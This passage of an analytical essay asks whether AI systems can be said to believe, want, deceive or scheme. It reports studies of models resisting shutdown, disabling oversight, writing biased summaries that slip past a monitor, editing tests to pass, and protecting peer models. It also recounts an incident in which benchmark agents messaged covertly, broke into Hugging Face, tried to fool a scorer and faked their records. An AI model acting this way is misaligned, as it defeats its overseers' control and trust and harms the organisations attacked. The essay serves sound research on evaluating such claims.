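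Goldstein and Levinstein also hesitate because a coding agent's goals come from the user and because its dispositions may be a patchwork left by different stages of training. The first reason is weak, since an employee can want to finish a task that a manager assigned. The patchwork is a better reason for doubt, and researchers can look for it in the network. Goldstein and Levinstein think representationalists are better placed than interpretationists because we have complete access to a model's insides but only limited evidence of its behaviour.

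### Behaviour first

Friedman and Duede argue the opposite, that internal methods are too fragile to establish what a model believes or wants, because the same internal evidence fits different mental states. Their best example is the difference between believing and accepting. A lawyer may accept for the length of a trial that her client is innocent, and reason and act on that basis, without believing it. An acceptance can guide behaviour, occur across many topics and fit with other acceptances, so it could meet most of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards. But acceptance changes with the practical situation, whereas belief changes with the evidence, so telling them apart requires changing both the stakes and the evidence and observing how the model responds.

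Friedman and Duede borrow a comparison from neuroscience. Nobody would discover flight by studying an ostrich feather by itself. Researchers have to see birds flap their wings before they can ask what feathers contribute. Friedman and Duede likewise want researchers to start with what models do across many kinds of conversation, with different tools, instructions and amounts of earlier text. They cite a study by Geng and colleagues, in which models gave an opinion on banning single-use plastics and then chose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read or debated, both their stated opinions and their choices shifted. Friedman and Duede point out that this result is useful whether or not the models have beliefs.

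The implanted-fact experiments support half of their case. A model that uses a false fact from its instructions but drops it when asked what it really thinks closely resembles the lawyer. The challenges distinguished it from a model that holds on to the fact, but the standard probe couldn't. However, once Sutradhar and Roger had rewarded their model for acting as if a fact were true, they could learn little from its good behaviour and needed readings from inside the network. The robot with ten stored tables is hard to judge from behaviour for the same reason, because its moves look exactly like planning. Internal evidence is fragile when researchers use it by itself, but it can rule out explanations that no amount of behavioural evidence could.

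### Is the search circular?

Researchers need the vocabulary of belief before they can begin any of this work, because they cannot tell from a language model's billions of numbers alone which pattern to look at. They find a truth direction by labelling statements true or false, and they decide whether implanting a fact has worked by asking how someone who believed it would act. Tsvetkov notes that they also write that a network "believes" a proposition, and that it no longer believes it once they disrupt a certain circuit. This may be only shorthand for a longer account of the computation, but researchers use it to choose which computation to study.

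Using the words "belief" and "goal" to guide the search isn't circular as long as the search can fail. Biologists spoke of genes for decades before they knew what genes were made of. They knew what role a gene was supposed to play, and they could have found that nothing played it. The search for beliefs has failed several times. Azaria and Mitchell's probe didn't track truth, and the model trained on inverse cube gravity didn't behave as if it believed or disbelieved it.

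Explaining a model's behaviour by its beliefs becomes circular when the same behaviour both defines the belief and serves as the evidence for it. Sutradhar and Roger say that by "believes" they mean that the model behaves as if it believes. Their belief rate therefore measures belief by definition, but it can't also show that an inner belief explains the behaviour. Only the readings from the Jacobian lens provide evidence about that, and they depend on which words the researchers chose to count.

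The choice of labels also affects what a probe finds. Probes for the Othello board gave very different results when researchers labelled the squares "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The researchers had started with the categories a person would use, but the network represented the board differently. A network may likewise have states that function partly as beliefs and partly as desires, and a researcher using a separate probe for each might find neither. Tools that look for features without labels, such as sparse autoencoders, reduce this risk, though researchers still have to interpret each feature.

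An engineer could collect runs in which the invoice agent games the test in different ways, then look for a direction that is active before every such trick and inactive when the agent repairs the function. If pushing the activations along this direction made the agent use whichever trick was available, and pushing them the other way made it report that the test still fails, she would have good evidence of a state that meets Fodor's conditions for wanting the test to pass. If the push only makes the agent try to edit the test file, even when the file is read-only, she has found a habit of editing that file.

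## Cases where AI systems are said to scheme, deceive or protect themselves

A programmer who wrongly thinks her agent wanted a test to pass may waste an afternoon on the wrong fix. The description matters much more when people say that an AI system deceived its users, resisted being switched off or schemed against its developers. A company that thinks its model misread an instruction will rewrite the instruction, but a company that thinks its model is working against it also has to stop trusting how the model behaves in safety tests.

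Researchers can check claims that an AI system schemes, deceives or protects itself by stating a rival explanation and then changing the situation so that the two explanations predict different behaviour. In several of the best-studied cases, the rival explanation attributes a different belief or desire to the system rather than describing a mechanism.

### Deception, reflex and fiction

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They would like a tool that warns developers when a model is deceiving them. To test it, they need examples that they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. They argue that researchers don't have enough of these, because labelling an example means saying what the model believed and wanted.

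Research on animals provides a scale for classifying deception. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. An opossum plays dead when it feels threatened, but by instinct. Only the poker player, who bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to think, deceives strategically. Some cases are hard to place, such as a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet and then plays in the garden. It may want its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining opens the door. Continuing to whine in the same way at an obviously sceptical owner suggests a learned habit.

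One of their AI examples is a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. Training rewarded the pair for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model came to describe the disfavoured applicants in more critical language. It may have been hiding its reasons from the monitor, or training may have left it with a reflex to write harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues would guess a reflex, because the task was so narrow, but they think it needs investigation. One check would be to tell the model that nobody is monitoring the next batch and that it can state its reasons openly. A model that had been concealing nationality might then mention it, whereas a reflex should produce the same harsh summaries as before. (A model that distrusted the announcement would also keep quiet,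 so only a change in the summaries would be informative.)

Like the interpretationists, Smith and colleagues count a system as having a belief to the extent that ascribing it helps people predict what the system does. Ascribing beliefs in this way often works well. For example, a developer who decides that Google's Gemini model "thinks" she is using one Python tool when she is using another can add a line to the prompt and get the right answer.

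Explaining behavior by beliefs and desires works less well for deception. An observer who knows any two of three things about an agent (its beliefs, its desires and its actions) can usually make a reasonable guess at the third. An animal probably wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, so an observer can work out its beliefs from its actions. With a language model, the observer is unsure of both the beliefs and the desires, and many combinations of the two would fit what it does. When a model that only converses contradicts itself, there may also be no other action to show which statement it believed.

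The model may also treat the situation as fiction. MASK, a test of honesty, includes a scenario in which the model is a secret service agent covering up an incident at a secure facility, and the President asks whether the documents there are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, which MASK would label dishonest. But its answer also described the agent's rigid posture and steady voice, so the model may have been writing a story for a reader who knew it was fiction.

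Smith and colleagues tested this by telling Gemini that it could stop role-playing and then asking it about itself. Gemini almost always dropped the character that a MASK prompt had given it. But when a prompt had told Gemini that it was Qwen, it was very hard to persuade otherwise. The models they tested also rated the Qwen prompts as far more plausible than the MASK scenarios. Smith and colleagues conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed what Gemini believed about itself, which would make its claim to be Qwen a mistake rather than a lie.

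They rejected the explanation that Gemini was just obeying its instructions, because "Pretend you are Qwen" didn't have the same effect. That doesn't quite rule it out, since permission to stop role-playing cancels an instruction to pretend but not a plain statement that the model is Qwen. An obedient model with no belief either way could therefore behave differently under the two prompts. A better test would be to give Gemini a task in which the right action depends on which model it is, without asking it who it is.

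Sometimes a model's further output weakens the case for deception. In another experiment, the prompt said that a correct answer would help the user make a weapon and allowed only a single letter in reply. Google's smaller model Gemma often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. Someone who wanted the user to believe the wrong answer wouldn't have added that explanation. Smith and colleagues suggest that Gemma was caught between refusing and following the format, though they allow that it may have been trying to deceive but couldn't leave out the explanation.

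Coding agents should be easier to judge because they act as well as talk, and the best evidence of deception is an action that contradicts what the agent says it believes. But when training leads models to modify tests in order to pass, Smith and colleagues think the behavior is probably closer to a reflex than to strategic deception. The programmer with the invoice could test this by telling her agent that a colleague reads every change to the test files. The warning should make little difference if the edit is a reflex, but if the agent edits the test to make her believe the function works, the warning gives it a reason to repair the function or hide the edit. The small model in the *Truthgate* pilot reported its edit every time, so it wasn't trying to create that belief.

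### Do models try to stay switched on?

Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, gave models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine they were running on. Some models, most notably OpenAI's o3, interfered with the shutdown. One explanation is that they wanted to survive, and another is that they wanted to finish the problems, which the user had also asked them to do.

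In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda built a similar environment and varied the instructions. They ran Gemini 2.5 Pro 1,000 times under each condition:

| Instructions | Runs in which the model complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance warning; the shutdown would interrupt the task | 7% |
| The model may get a shutdown message and must comply | 84% |
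| Complying with the shutdown takes priority over all other instructions | 100% |
| The same, and the shutdown will wipe the model and replace it | 100% |
| Shut down after handing in the answers | 100% |

The first figure is less alarming than it looks, because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was the request that would shut it down. They counted a model that first tried to submit its answers early as non-compliant, whereas Palisade had counted only successful sabotage. The clearest instructions also worked on o3 and the smaller OpenAI model o4-mini, neither of which tried to avoid shutdown in 500 runs.

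Reasoning models write out intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before they act. Whenever Gemini failed to comply after the advance warning, its chain of thought mentioned a need to complete the task or at least not lose its progress. In 89% of these runs, the chain of thought also included speculation about whether the shutdown message was part of the real challenge. If a model takes the message for a puzzle, it may not be treating it as a threat.

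Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions caused the resistance, and that it points to a risk of accidents more than to models with their own agenda. But the second condition was not very ambiguous, since the user had said in advance that the model must comply. It might be more accurate to say that the model had two instructions and didn't reliably prioritize the right one. Some failures did come from confusion, though. The model sometimes took no action, apparently because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, so the clearest instructions also included a direction to keep requesting problems.

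The threat to wipe the model is a weak test of whether it wants to survive, because the researchers added it to instructions that already produced full compliance. A model with a weak desire to survive might still have obeyed such a clear order. A more sensitive test would add the threat to the second condition and check whether compliance fell below 84%. The last condition is better evidence, because a model that wanted to survive would still want to after finishing its maths, but Gemini, o3 and o4-mini complied every time. Rajamanoharan and Nanda still think the models could have a mild preference for staying on, which they think this environment is too noisy to measure.

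Palisade's follow-up, *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, also found less resistance with clearer instructions, but OpenAI's models still showed some, even when the instructions gave shutdown priority over everything else. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their environment and found that it worked less well than their own, although a person would take the two instructions to mean much the same thing.

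*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (2026) covers more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted the shutdown to complete a simple task. Rates varied widely between models and depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow shutdown was. Models were also less likely to obey this instruction in the system prompt, where developers usually put their standing rules, than in the user's message. A desire to survive or to finish the task doesn't predict this difference. To explain it, researchers would probably have to look at how training taught the models to treat the two kinds of message.

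In the discussion of the Google DeepMind analysis, one critic argued that explaining the results by "ambiguity" leaves out what makes these experiments interesting. A capable system has some reason to avoid shutdown because staying switched on helps with almost any goal, an idea AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. A clear order can override that reasoning in one case, but developers can't write an order for every case. A co-author replied that the results can be explained by a narrow version of this idea, in which a model told to do a task sees that shutdown would prevent it, and that they don't show training has given models a general tendency to preserve themselves. The critic answered that the narrow reasoning would become general if a model just applied it to more tasks.

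The author is right about what the experiment shows, but the critic may still be right about more capable systems. Researchers could help settle this by training a goal into a model instead of stating it in the prompt, then ordering a shutdown that would prevent the model from achieving it. If the model resisted, the reason couldn't be a conflict between two of the user's instructions.

Models may also act to protect one another. Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research into "peer preservation", which became more common when models knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be reproducing patterns from human data, or might have a general aversion to harming other agents, "or perhaps something resembling AI solidarity". The first suggestion is about the behaviour's origin and the others are about its motive, so all three could be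 true, since a model could have learned either motive from human data. A better alternative to the solidarity explanation is that models hesitate before any destructive and irreversible command. Researchers could test this by asking a model to delete something else of value, such as a colleague's only backup, under otherwise identical instructions. If it resisted just as often, solidarity between AI systems would not be needed to explain the behaviour.

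### What the Hugging Face agents were "motivated" by

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which they must break into test software through a specified weakness. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and chains of thought.

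In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer" (the program that decides whether an agent has passed) rather than by stealing answer keys. They hedge this sentence with "seemed" and "primarily", and its subject is the attack, not any particular agent. Elsewhere they write more directly that agents "were motivated" to help their peers.

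The Decoder's earlier article *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* gave a different motive, saying the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. Both explanations attribute beliefs and desires to the agents, but they predict different behaviour, since agents that only want solutions should lose interest once they have them.

Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the string that each task required as proof of success. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and concluded that the scorer would also check their records and fail any agent that had obtained the string in an unintended way. OpenAI hadn't implemented this check. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents could have scored perfectly by submitting what they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to make their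 answers seem legitimate, and some warned newcomers not to look at the string, so that their records would stay clean.

This is the best evidence for the motive that Wijk and colleagues describe, stronger than their count of what agents wrote. An AI model labelled the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, allowing several reasons per agent. It labelled 97 agents as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, which barely separates the two motives. When it had to pick a main motive, it chose the scorer for about 60% of agents and solutions or records for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues hadn't checked these labels carefully and thought the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

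An account without motives could list every command and message. It could also include facts about training, for example that reinforcement learning had rewarded passing scores. A reader would then expect some kind of cheating, but not that agents with working answers would hold them back. The agents' false belief about the scorer explains this. To test that explanation, researchers could rerun the benchmark in a sealed environment and truthfully tell some agents that the scorer looks only at the answer. If the explanation is right, those agents should submit the answer and stop, rather than keep exploring as they would if they were acting out of habit. Wijk and colleagues couldn't have run this test on the research model behind about 95% of the agents, because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

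Wanting a passing score doesn't explain everything the agents did either. One agent wanted to email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others whether they agreed. Another objected that this would be social engineering, which means manipulating a person to gain access, and the first agent dropped the idea. If the agents had wanted to pass by any means, they would have sent the email. Instead, they kept to a rule about contacting people even as they were breaking into a company's servers.

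Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) highlighted agents that described "sacrificing" themselves for the "swarm". Some agents volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own runs, and several wrote about helping their peers. But one volunteer wrote that its utility was "maybe already near zero", because it expected the scorer to reject it anyway. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment withdrew from its own attempt shortly before submitting, after judging the risk to its task too high. The volunteers may have been altruistic, may have expected to fail anyway, or may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. An OpenAI researcher mentioned that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases, but the investigation didn't cover how training had produced their behaviour. To separate these explanations, researchers would have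 to vary whether an agent can still pass its own task and whether the request comes from another agent or a user.

The agents' attempts to fool the scorer come closer to strategic deception than the secret agent's answer to the President does. Their attempts depended on what they thought the scorer would see. For example, agents that could edit one set of logs recognised that the scorer probably used a different set. About 7% of the agents successfully faked entries in their own records, though every case Wijk and colleagues found was a small, obvious test. The agents rarely wrote about hiding anything from people.

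Researchers don't always have access to the agents' reasoning. In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, analysts describe about 18,000 posts that agents left on an old German-language wiki while sharing answers to a research task. They define "collude" to mean that the agents cooperated to gain an advantage in a way their developers didn't intend, a definition readers can check against the posts. They add that the agents' chains of thought would probably reveal much more about their motivations. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish both the "motives" behind them and how training and deployment produced those motives. That would require describing the systems both by their motives and by mechanism, and public accounts so far have mostly covered the motives.

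### The comparison with signing apes

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues warn that research on AI scheming could repeat the failure of earlier research on ape language. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee named Washoe and taught her American Sign Language. She learned 132 signs and, on first seeing a swan, signed "water bird". Other researchers reported similar feats, and by 1978 many thought apes were about to become language users.

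The psychologist Herb Terrace hoped for the same from his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, but he recorded every session and counted the signs. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's best-known "sentence" was a 16-sign jumble of repeated demands for an orange. Nim may have learned only that signing more brought treats sooner. Funding for the field collapsed after Terrace published his results.

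Summerfield and colleagues attribute mistaken claims about apes learning sign language to excitement about an astonishing idea, researchers who badly wanted it to be true, reliance on anecdotes without controls, and a failure to say what else could explain the signs. They see the same weaknesses in research on AI scheming, which they define as covertly and strategically pursuing misaligned goals. In one experiment, researchers told models to achieve their goal "at all costs" and that "nothing else matters", then let them discover that their developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. The emphatic instruction may have prompted this behavior, much as trainers prompted the apes' signs, so the experiment needs a comparison in which models get the same scenario without that instruction.

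They also distinguish whether a model can do something (capability) from whether it tends to (propensity). This limits their complaint about anecdotes, because a single well-documented case can show that a model is able to deceive, though not how often it would do so unprompted. Similarly, one real conversation with Washoe would have shown that a chimpanzee could learn language.

Summerfield and colleagues ask researchers to avoid unwarranted mentalistic language. Smith and colleagues thought it might be useful to measure only behaviour, such as whether a model acts differently when it is obviously being tested. But they point out that strategic deception is difficult to discuss without referring to beliefs and goals, because deceiving someone involves wanting them to believe something false. The two positions are compatible if "unwarranted" means that nobody has tried to rule out a simpler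 explanation. Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested a simpler explanation in the shutdown case, and it still refers to what the model was trying to do.

Mother Jones reported that Ajeya Cotra, one of the Hugging Face investigators, wrote that she wasn't sure there would be another warning before it was too late. Such urgency is a good reason to publish early and take precautions before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't justify lowering the standard for saying what a model wants, because precautions designed for the wrong motive may not work. Summerfield and colleagues accept that preliminary findings can be useful, and say they want better methods because they take the risks seriously.

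The Hugging Face attack avoids one of their criticisms, because nobody told the agents that nothing else mattered or steered them towards the attack, but it is more exposed to another. The records were so long that Wijk and colleagues had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind some of the attacking agents, to read most of them. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. One of its summaries failed to make clear that an agent had been plainly malicious and deceptive. A second copy's review of the case suggested that the first may have overstated how concerning the behaviour was. Francine Patterson, who called herself the mother of the gorilla Koko, was similarly accused by colleagues of reading too much into Koko's signs.

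Summerfield and colleagues break the claim that an AI system schemes into parts that researchers can check separately: the system has goals people don't want it to have, pursues them without instruction, knows that people object and hides what it is doing, and knows that it is an AI system whose training or testing it could influence. The evidence on the Hugging Face agents differs from part to part, and calling all of their behaviour "scheming" would hide those differences. The agents attacked a company without instruction, and some wrote that this was outside what the user had authorised. They tried to deceive a scorer, but showed little sign of trying to deceive people. Their main goal seems to have been to pass the task OpenAI had given them.

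### Will the description hold in a new situation?

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argues that even if a belief-desire description fits everything an AI system has done, it does not by itself justify predicting that the system will cause a catastrophe. People who argue that AI poses a catastrophic risk usually predict that a system will do something it has never done before, and they explain this by saying it is an agent with the wrong goal. If "agent" only means a system whose behaviour people can reliably predict from beliefs and desires, they have established that reliability only in the situations they have observed, none of which included a catastrophe. They still have to explain why the same description should work in a situation that does. Shah accepts the intentional stance as an account of what people ordinarily mean by an agent, but he thinks the argument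 about risk needs something more, such as knowledge of the mechanism, measured trends, or an analysis of which solutions training tends to find.

Only the goal description predicts what the robot on its grid will do when the charger is somewhere new, but nothing in the record of its moves shows that this prediction is right. People can trust such a prediction about a chess computer because they know that programmers built it to win in any position, and they can trust one about other people because of a long shared history. People have no comparable reason to trust a description of a language model in circumstances far from its training and testing.

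One reply to Shah is that a good belief-desire description should have to predict behaviour in unfamiliar situations as well as fit past behaviour. To build such a description, researchers would need to know something about what causes the behaviour, but this knowledge would support talk of goals rather than replace it. The reply seems right as a defence of describing systems by beliefs and goals, but it concedes Shah's main point, because researchers can't get that knowledge from the description's fit with past behaviour.

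The Hugging Face attack is a partial test of whether attributing goals to AI systems helps predict what they do. Someone who had seen coding agents edit tests and concluded only that they edit tests would not have expected an attack on another company. The conclusion that they want a passing score and will look for a way to get one would have been a better guide. A reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, an essay by one of the investigators, suggested a similar explanation, that the system was trying very hard to complete its task. But that explanation came afterwards, and as the essay's title indicates, the attack surprised an expert who already knew that agents cheat. No one could have predicted from the goal alone that hundreds of agents would cooperate, that some would risk their own tasks for others, or that they would refuse to send an email.

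Shah's objection also applies to reassuring descriptions, such as the claim that Gemini just wants to follow instructions and resists shutdown only when they are unclear. That claim fits all 1,000 runs with clear instructions in the shutdown experiments, but those runs all took place in one simple environment. Rajamanoharan and Nanda say that resistance could easily return in a modified version.

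Researchers may not always be able to identify the mechanism behind a behavior, even in principle. Smith and colleagues describe a chess program that often plays discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another. An opponent can learn to expect this, but the program need not represent discovered attacks anywhere, since each one may arise separately from its search for good moves. A tendency to deceive could be similar. If so, researchers who looked inside the network for a single cause would not find one, even though the tendency was real.

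Suppose the programmer's agent has worked for a month, and "it wants the tests to pass" fits its logs well. The company now plans to let it release software to customers, with an order to stop at six o'clock whether or not the tests pass. If the agent has a strong and general desire for passing tests, it may ignore the order or find a new way to make them pass. If it only has a habit of editing test files, or mainly follows the clearest instruction it has, it will stop. The company can't tell from the logs which of these is true, because nobody told the agent to stop during that month.

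Before the company relies on the agent, the programmer can recreate the situation in an isolated copy of the system. She can order the agent to stop when the tests are failing, when they are about to pass and when they have already passed, varying the wording each time. If it ignores the order only while tests are failing, that supports the explanation that it wants them to pass. If it stops reliably under one wording but not another, Rajamanoharan and Nanda's explanation for Gemini fits better. She should also ask the model's developer whether training ever rewarded it for stopping with a task unfinished. If training rewarded only finished tasks, she has reason to expect the agent to ignore orders to stop, even if she is wrong about what it wants.

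## How the choice of words affects readers and users

The programmer's manager, the company's customers and perhaps a regulator will know only what she writes about the agent. She can write that "it wanted the tests to pass" or use more technical wording. Her choice could affect how much they trust the agent, what they expect it to do and whom they blame when an invoice is wrong. Computer scientists have warned about words like "wanted" for fifty years, but most experiments on how such words affect readers are recent.

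### Two old warnings

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976) criticised his own field's habit of naming parts of a program after the abilities the programmer hoped they would have. He called these names wishful mnemonics. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND hasn't shown that it understands anything, and he may fool other people and above all himself. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 instead, to see whether the researcher could still convince anyone that it performed part of understanding. *Wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes this suggestion via the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell.

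A coding agent's harness might contain a function called "verify_work" that only checks that the test command ended without an error. A developer who sees "verify_work: OK" in the log will probably assume that something verified the work. If the log showed "G0034: OK", she would have to look up what the function does. But McDermott's test, which replaces a suggestive name with a meaningless one, doesn't permanently rule out mental words. The evidence that Othello-GPT contains a representation of the board would be just as convincing if the researchers had called it G0034.

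The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra (1983), in *The fruits of misunderstanding*, thought anthropomorphism, or describing things in human terms, was the worst of computing's misleading metaphors. He had seen people write that programs were trying, wanting, believing and knowing things. He argued that programmers who think this way put themselves in the program's place and follow it through one run after another, but there are far too many possible runs for that. He wanted them to treat the text of a program as a mathematical object and reason about all its runs at once.

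In his 1985 lecture *On anthropomorphism in science*, Dijkstra said that once people describe a thing in human terms, "we immediately lose our control over which human connotations we drag into the picture". He described watching a film of amoebae with about a hundred other scientists. When the two halves of a dividing amoeba finally broke apart, the whole room sighed with relief, because everyone had felt how much the halves "wanted" to get loose. He also told a mock history of physics in which stones fall because they want to reach the centre of the earth, and heavier stones want it more. When Galileo finds that heavy stones fall no faster, the explanation is that they are also lazier.

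His argument about reasoning from the program's text applies to the harness, which is ordinary code, but doesn't help much with the network, because nobody wrote down how it should choose which file to edit. His point about connotations applies very well. "Wanted" suggests guilt and secrecy, which is why the programmer expected a cover-up when she imagined her agent as a dishonest contractor. The lazy stone is also a good warning against defending a description by adding another desire each time it fails.

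### What experiments on wording have found

*Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested how short videos affect what Americans with little knowledge of AI think language models can do. One video explained that language models predict the next word, another gave tips for using them as tools, and a third presented them as companions. A fourth group saw no video. All 470 participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how capable language models are of 40 things, ranging from remembering to getting hungry. The average rating was 3.37 after the companion video, compared with 2.89 with no video. The companion video also raised ratings for abilities it hadn't mentioned, from 2.66 to 3.05.

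However, those viewers heard a claim about the system as well as different wording. The video told them that talking to a language model is like talking to a close friend who truly cares about them. The result for the machine video is more useful here. Its viewers gave an average rating of 2.80, which wasn't reliably different from the rating without a video. A five-minute explanation of next-word prediction probably won't do much to stop people from seeing minds in chatbots.

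Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, varied the wording of short pitches for eight pairs of imaginary products. Each of their 954 participants saw one product of a pair described in mental or biological terms and the other without them, and chose the one they would trust more. In the first of two studies, 185 of 323 people (57%) chose whichever of two recommender systems was presented as a thinker. For two self-driving vehicles, one of them presented as acting independently, the split was 162 to 152. Across all the products, people were no more likely to trust the ones with human-like descriptions. But each choice was between two different products, so a preference for one product may have hidden a small effect of the wording.

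The best test so far is by Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They edited published articles about language models and recommendation systems into two versions each. One version stated that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", and the other that nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them. Participants read seven or eight pages in one of the versions. Before and after reading, they answered questions about who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether people will lose control of it, whether it will replace workers, whether safety testing works and whether AI is good for society.

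The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the data are if the wording matters with how probable they are if it doesn't. They could therefore distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. For both technologies together, the evidence favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and was inconclusive on one. For the articles on language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven measures, was inconclusive on five, and weakly favoured an effect on one, about whether AI will teach as well as human teachers.

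Hou and colleagues also gave a separate group articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check whether a single reading could change opinions. The group became more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident in safety testing (about 37). But their views about losing control did not clearly change, and the evidence favoured no change in how much responsibility they gave to users and developers. The check therefore shows that the method can detect changed opinions about AI's effect on society, but not that it can detect changes in how much responsibility people assign.

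The evidence on blame is mixed. In Hou and colleagues' less human-like articles on recommendation systems, companies "use" the systems to influence what people buy, while in the other version the systems do the influencing. That difference didn't seem to affect how much responsibility readers gave to developers or to the AI. But *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Petersen and Almor in which describing an AI system as an agent rather than an instrument changed how people divided responsibility for harm between the system and its creators. Hou and colleagues asked about harms unrelated to their articles, so wording might still matter in an account of the harm itself, such as a report on the wrong invoice.

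Some mental words may also affect users' trust more than others. Freire and colleagues describe a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who credited ChatGPT with more knowledge, memory and reasoning were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to do so. The study doesn't show that the attributions caused the trust, but it suggests that a company worried about over-reliance should be more careful with "knows" than with "feels".

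None of these experiments asked people to predict what a particular system would do next, which the programmer's readers need to do. A researcher could give developers different descriptions of the agent's edit to the test, then ask them what the agent will do if the test file is read-only and whether its report will mention the edit. If the descriptions led to the same predictions, the programmer could choose the shortest.

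### More mental language, and rules against it

Readers see this language every day, so a single-session study may miss an effect that builds up over years. Freire and colleagues report that Ibrahim and Cheng, using an automated measure, found human-like descriptions becoming more common in the abstracts of computer science papers, including papers on language models. Inie and colleagues see signs of a similar trend in the news. The systems have changed too, so a rising count doesn't show that writers have become careless. For example, a writer has more reason to use "try" for a coding agent that tries three ways around a locked file than for a spam filter.

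Emily Tucker, who directs the Center on Privacy & Technology at Georgetown Law, announced in 2022 that she intended to stop using "artificial intelligence", "AI" and "machine learning" because the terms would lead the public to overestimate what the technology can do. Inie and colleagues write "probabilistic automation" instead. Neither change would help the programmer much, because "the probabilistic automation wanted the test to pass" raises the same questions.

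According to Freire and colleagues, Mitchell would replace "the AI system knows the answer" with "the AI system's output contains that answer", and Kambhampati and colleagues would call a model's chain of thought "intermediate computations". Freire and colleagues want researchers to write "we observe that the outputs reach a score similar to people's" instead of saying that ChatGPT performs at a human level. This is a good rule for reporting measurements because it makes clear who did the measuring. Freire and colleagues still accept mental words as shorthand when the writer makes clear how much they are meant to cover.

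### Hullman's two essays

In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), the computer scientist Jessica Hullman satirizes an audience that enforces such rules strictly. A speaker trying to report how language models make medical decisions refers to the models' "beliefs", and the audience objects. He tries "subjective distributions", but they object that "subjective" implies that somebody is having an experience. They also reject "belief-like representation", "risk representations" and "pseudo-probability representations". By the time he resorts to "states", the talk is over and nobody has learned anything about medical decisions.

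The speaker was using "belief" in its standard decision-theory sense, to mean a probability that somebody states or acts on. Commenters disagreed about what he should have done. One doubted that any number of caveats would have satisfied this audience, and compared the objectors to people who complain when biologists say that an organ is "designed" for a purpose. Another replied that such talk has made evolution harder to explain to sceptics. The commenter Dale Lehman found the essay belittling because "belief" invites people to think of a language model as a person. Somebody else mentioned a well-known economics paper on how Harold Zurcher decided when to replace bus engines. Its method used only his decisions, and would have worked the same way if he hadn't been human.

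The most practical suggestion was for the speaker to explain once, at the start, that his terms come from methods for studying people and that models may not have beliefs in the same sense. This would work in a seminar, where everyone hears the explanation, but it works less well in an incident report, because journalists and managers will quote one sentence and leave out the definitions.

A few months later, in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers* (2026), Hullman complained that computer scientists tolerate the abuse of words. When AI systems didn't work very well, everyone could tell that a label like "learning" expressed a hope. Now that they do work, it is harder to tell whether someone who writes "reasoning" is choosing a convenient word, making a scientific claim or selling a product. But she also sees no principled line between systems that really have beliefs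 and systems that are merely convenient to treat as if they did. She half-jokingly proposes writing "so-called reasoning", or putting "fake" in front of the human word, as in "fake thinking trace".

Calling a chain of thought "so-called" is harmless, but calling it "fake" goes too far. A developer who sees the label "fake" may not bother to read the chain of thought, which can be useful evidence even if it doesn't faithfully record how the model reached its answer. In the shutdown experiments, for example, Gemini's chains of thought gave researchers a clue to why the model hadn't complied.

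One commenter on this essay used a language model for help with home repairs. It mixed expert-level advice with physically impossible instructions, and he found the errors harder to notice because the sentences sounded right. He now writes that models "have been designed to output syntax" to remind himself to be careful. That is a good reason for his choice of words, but the reminder depends on him already knowing what to be careful about.

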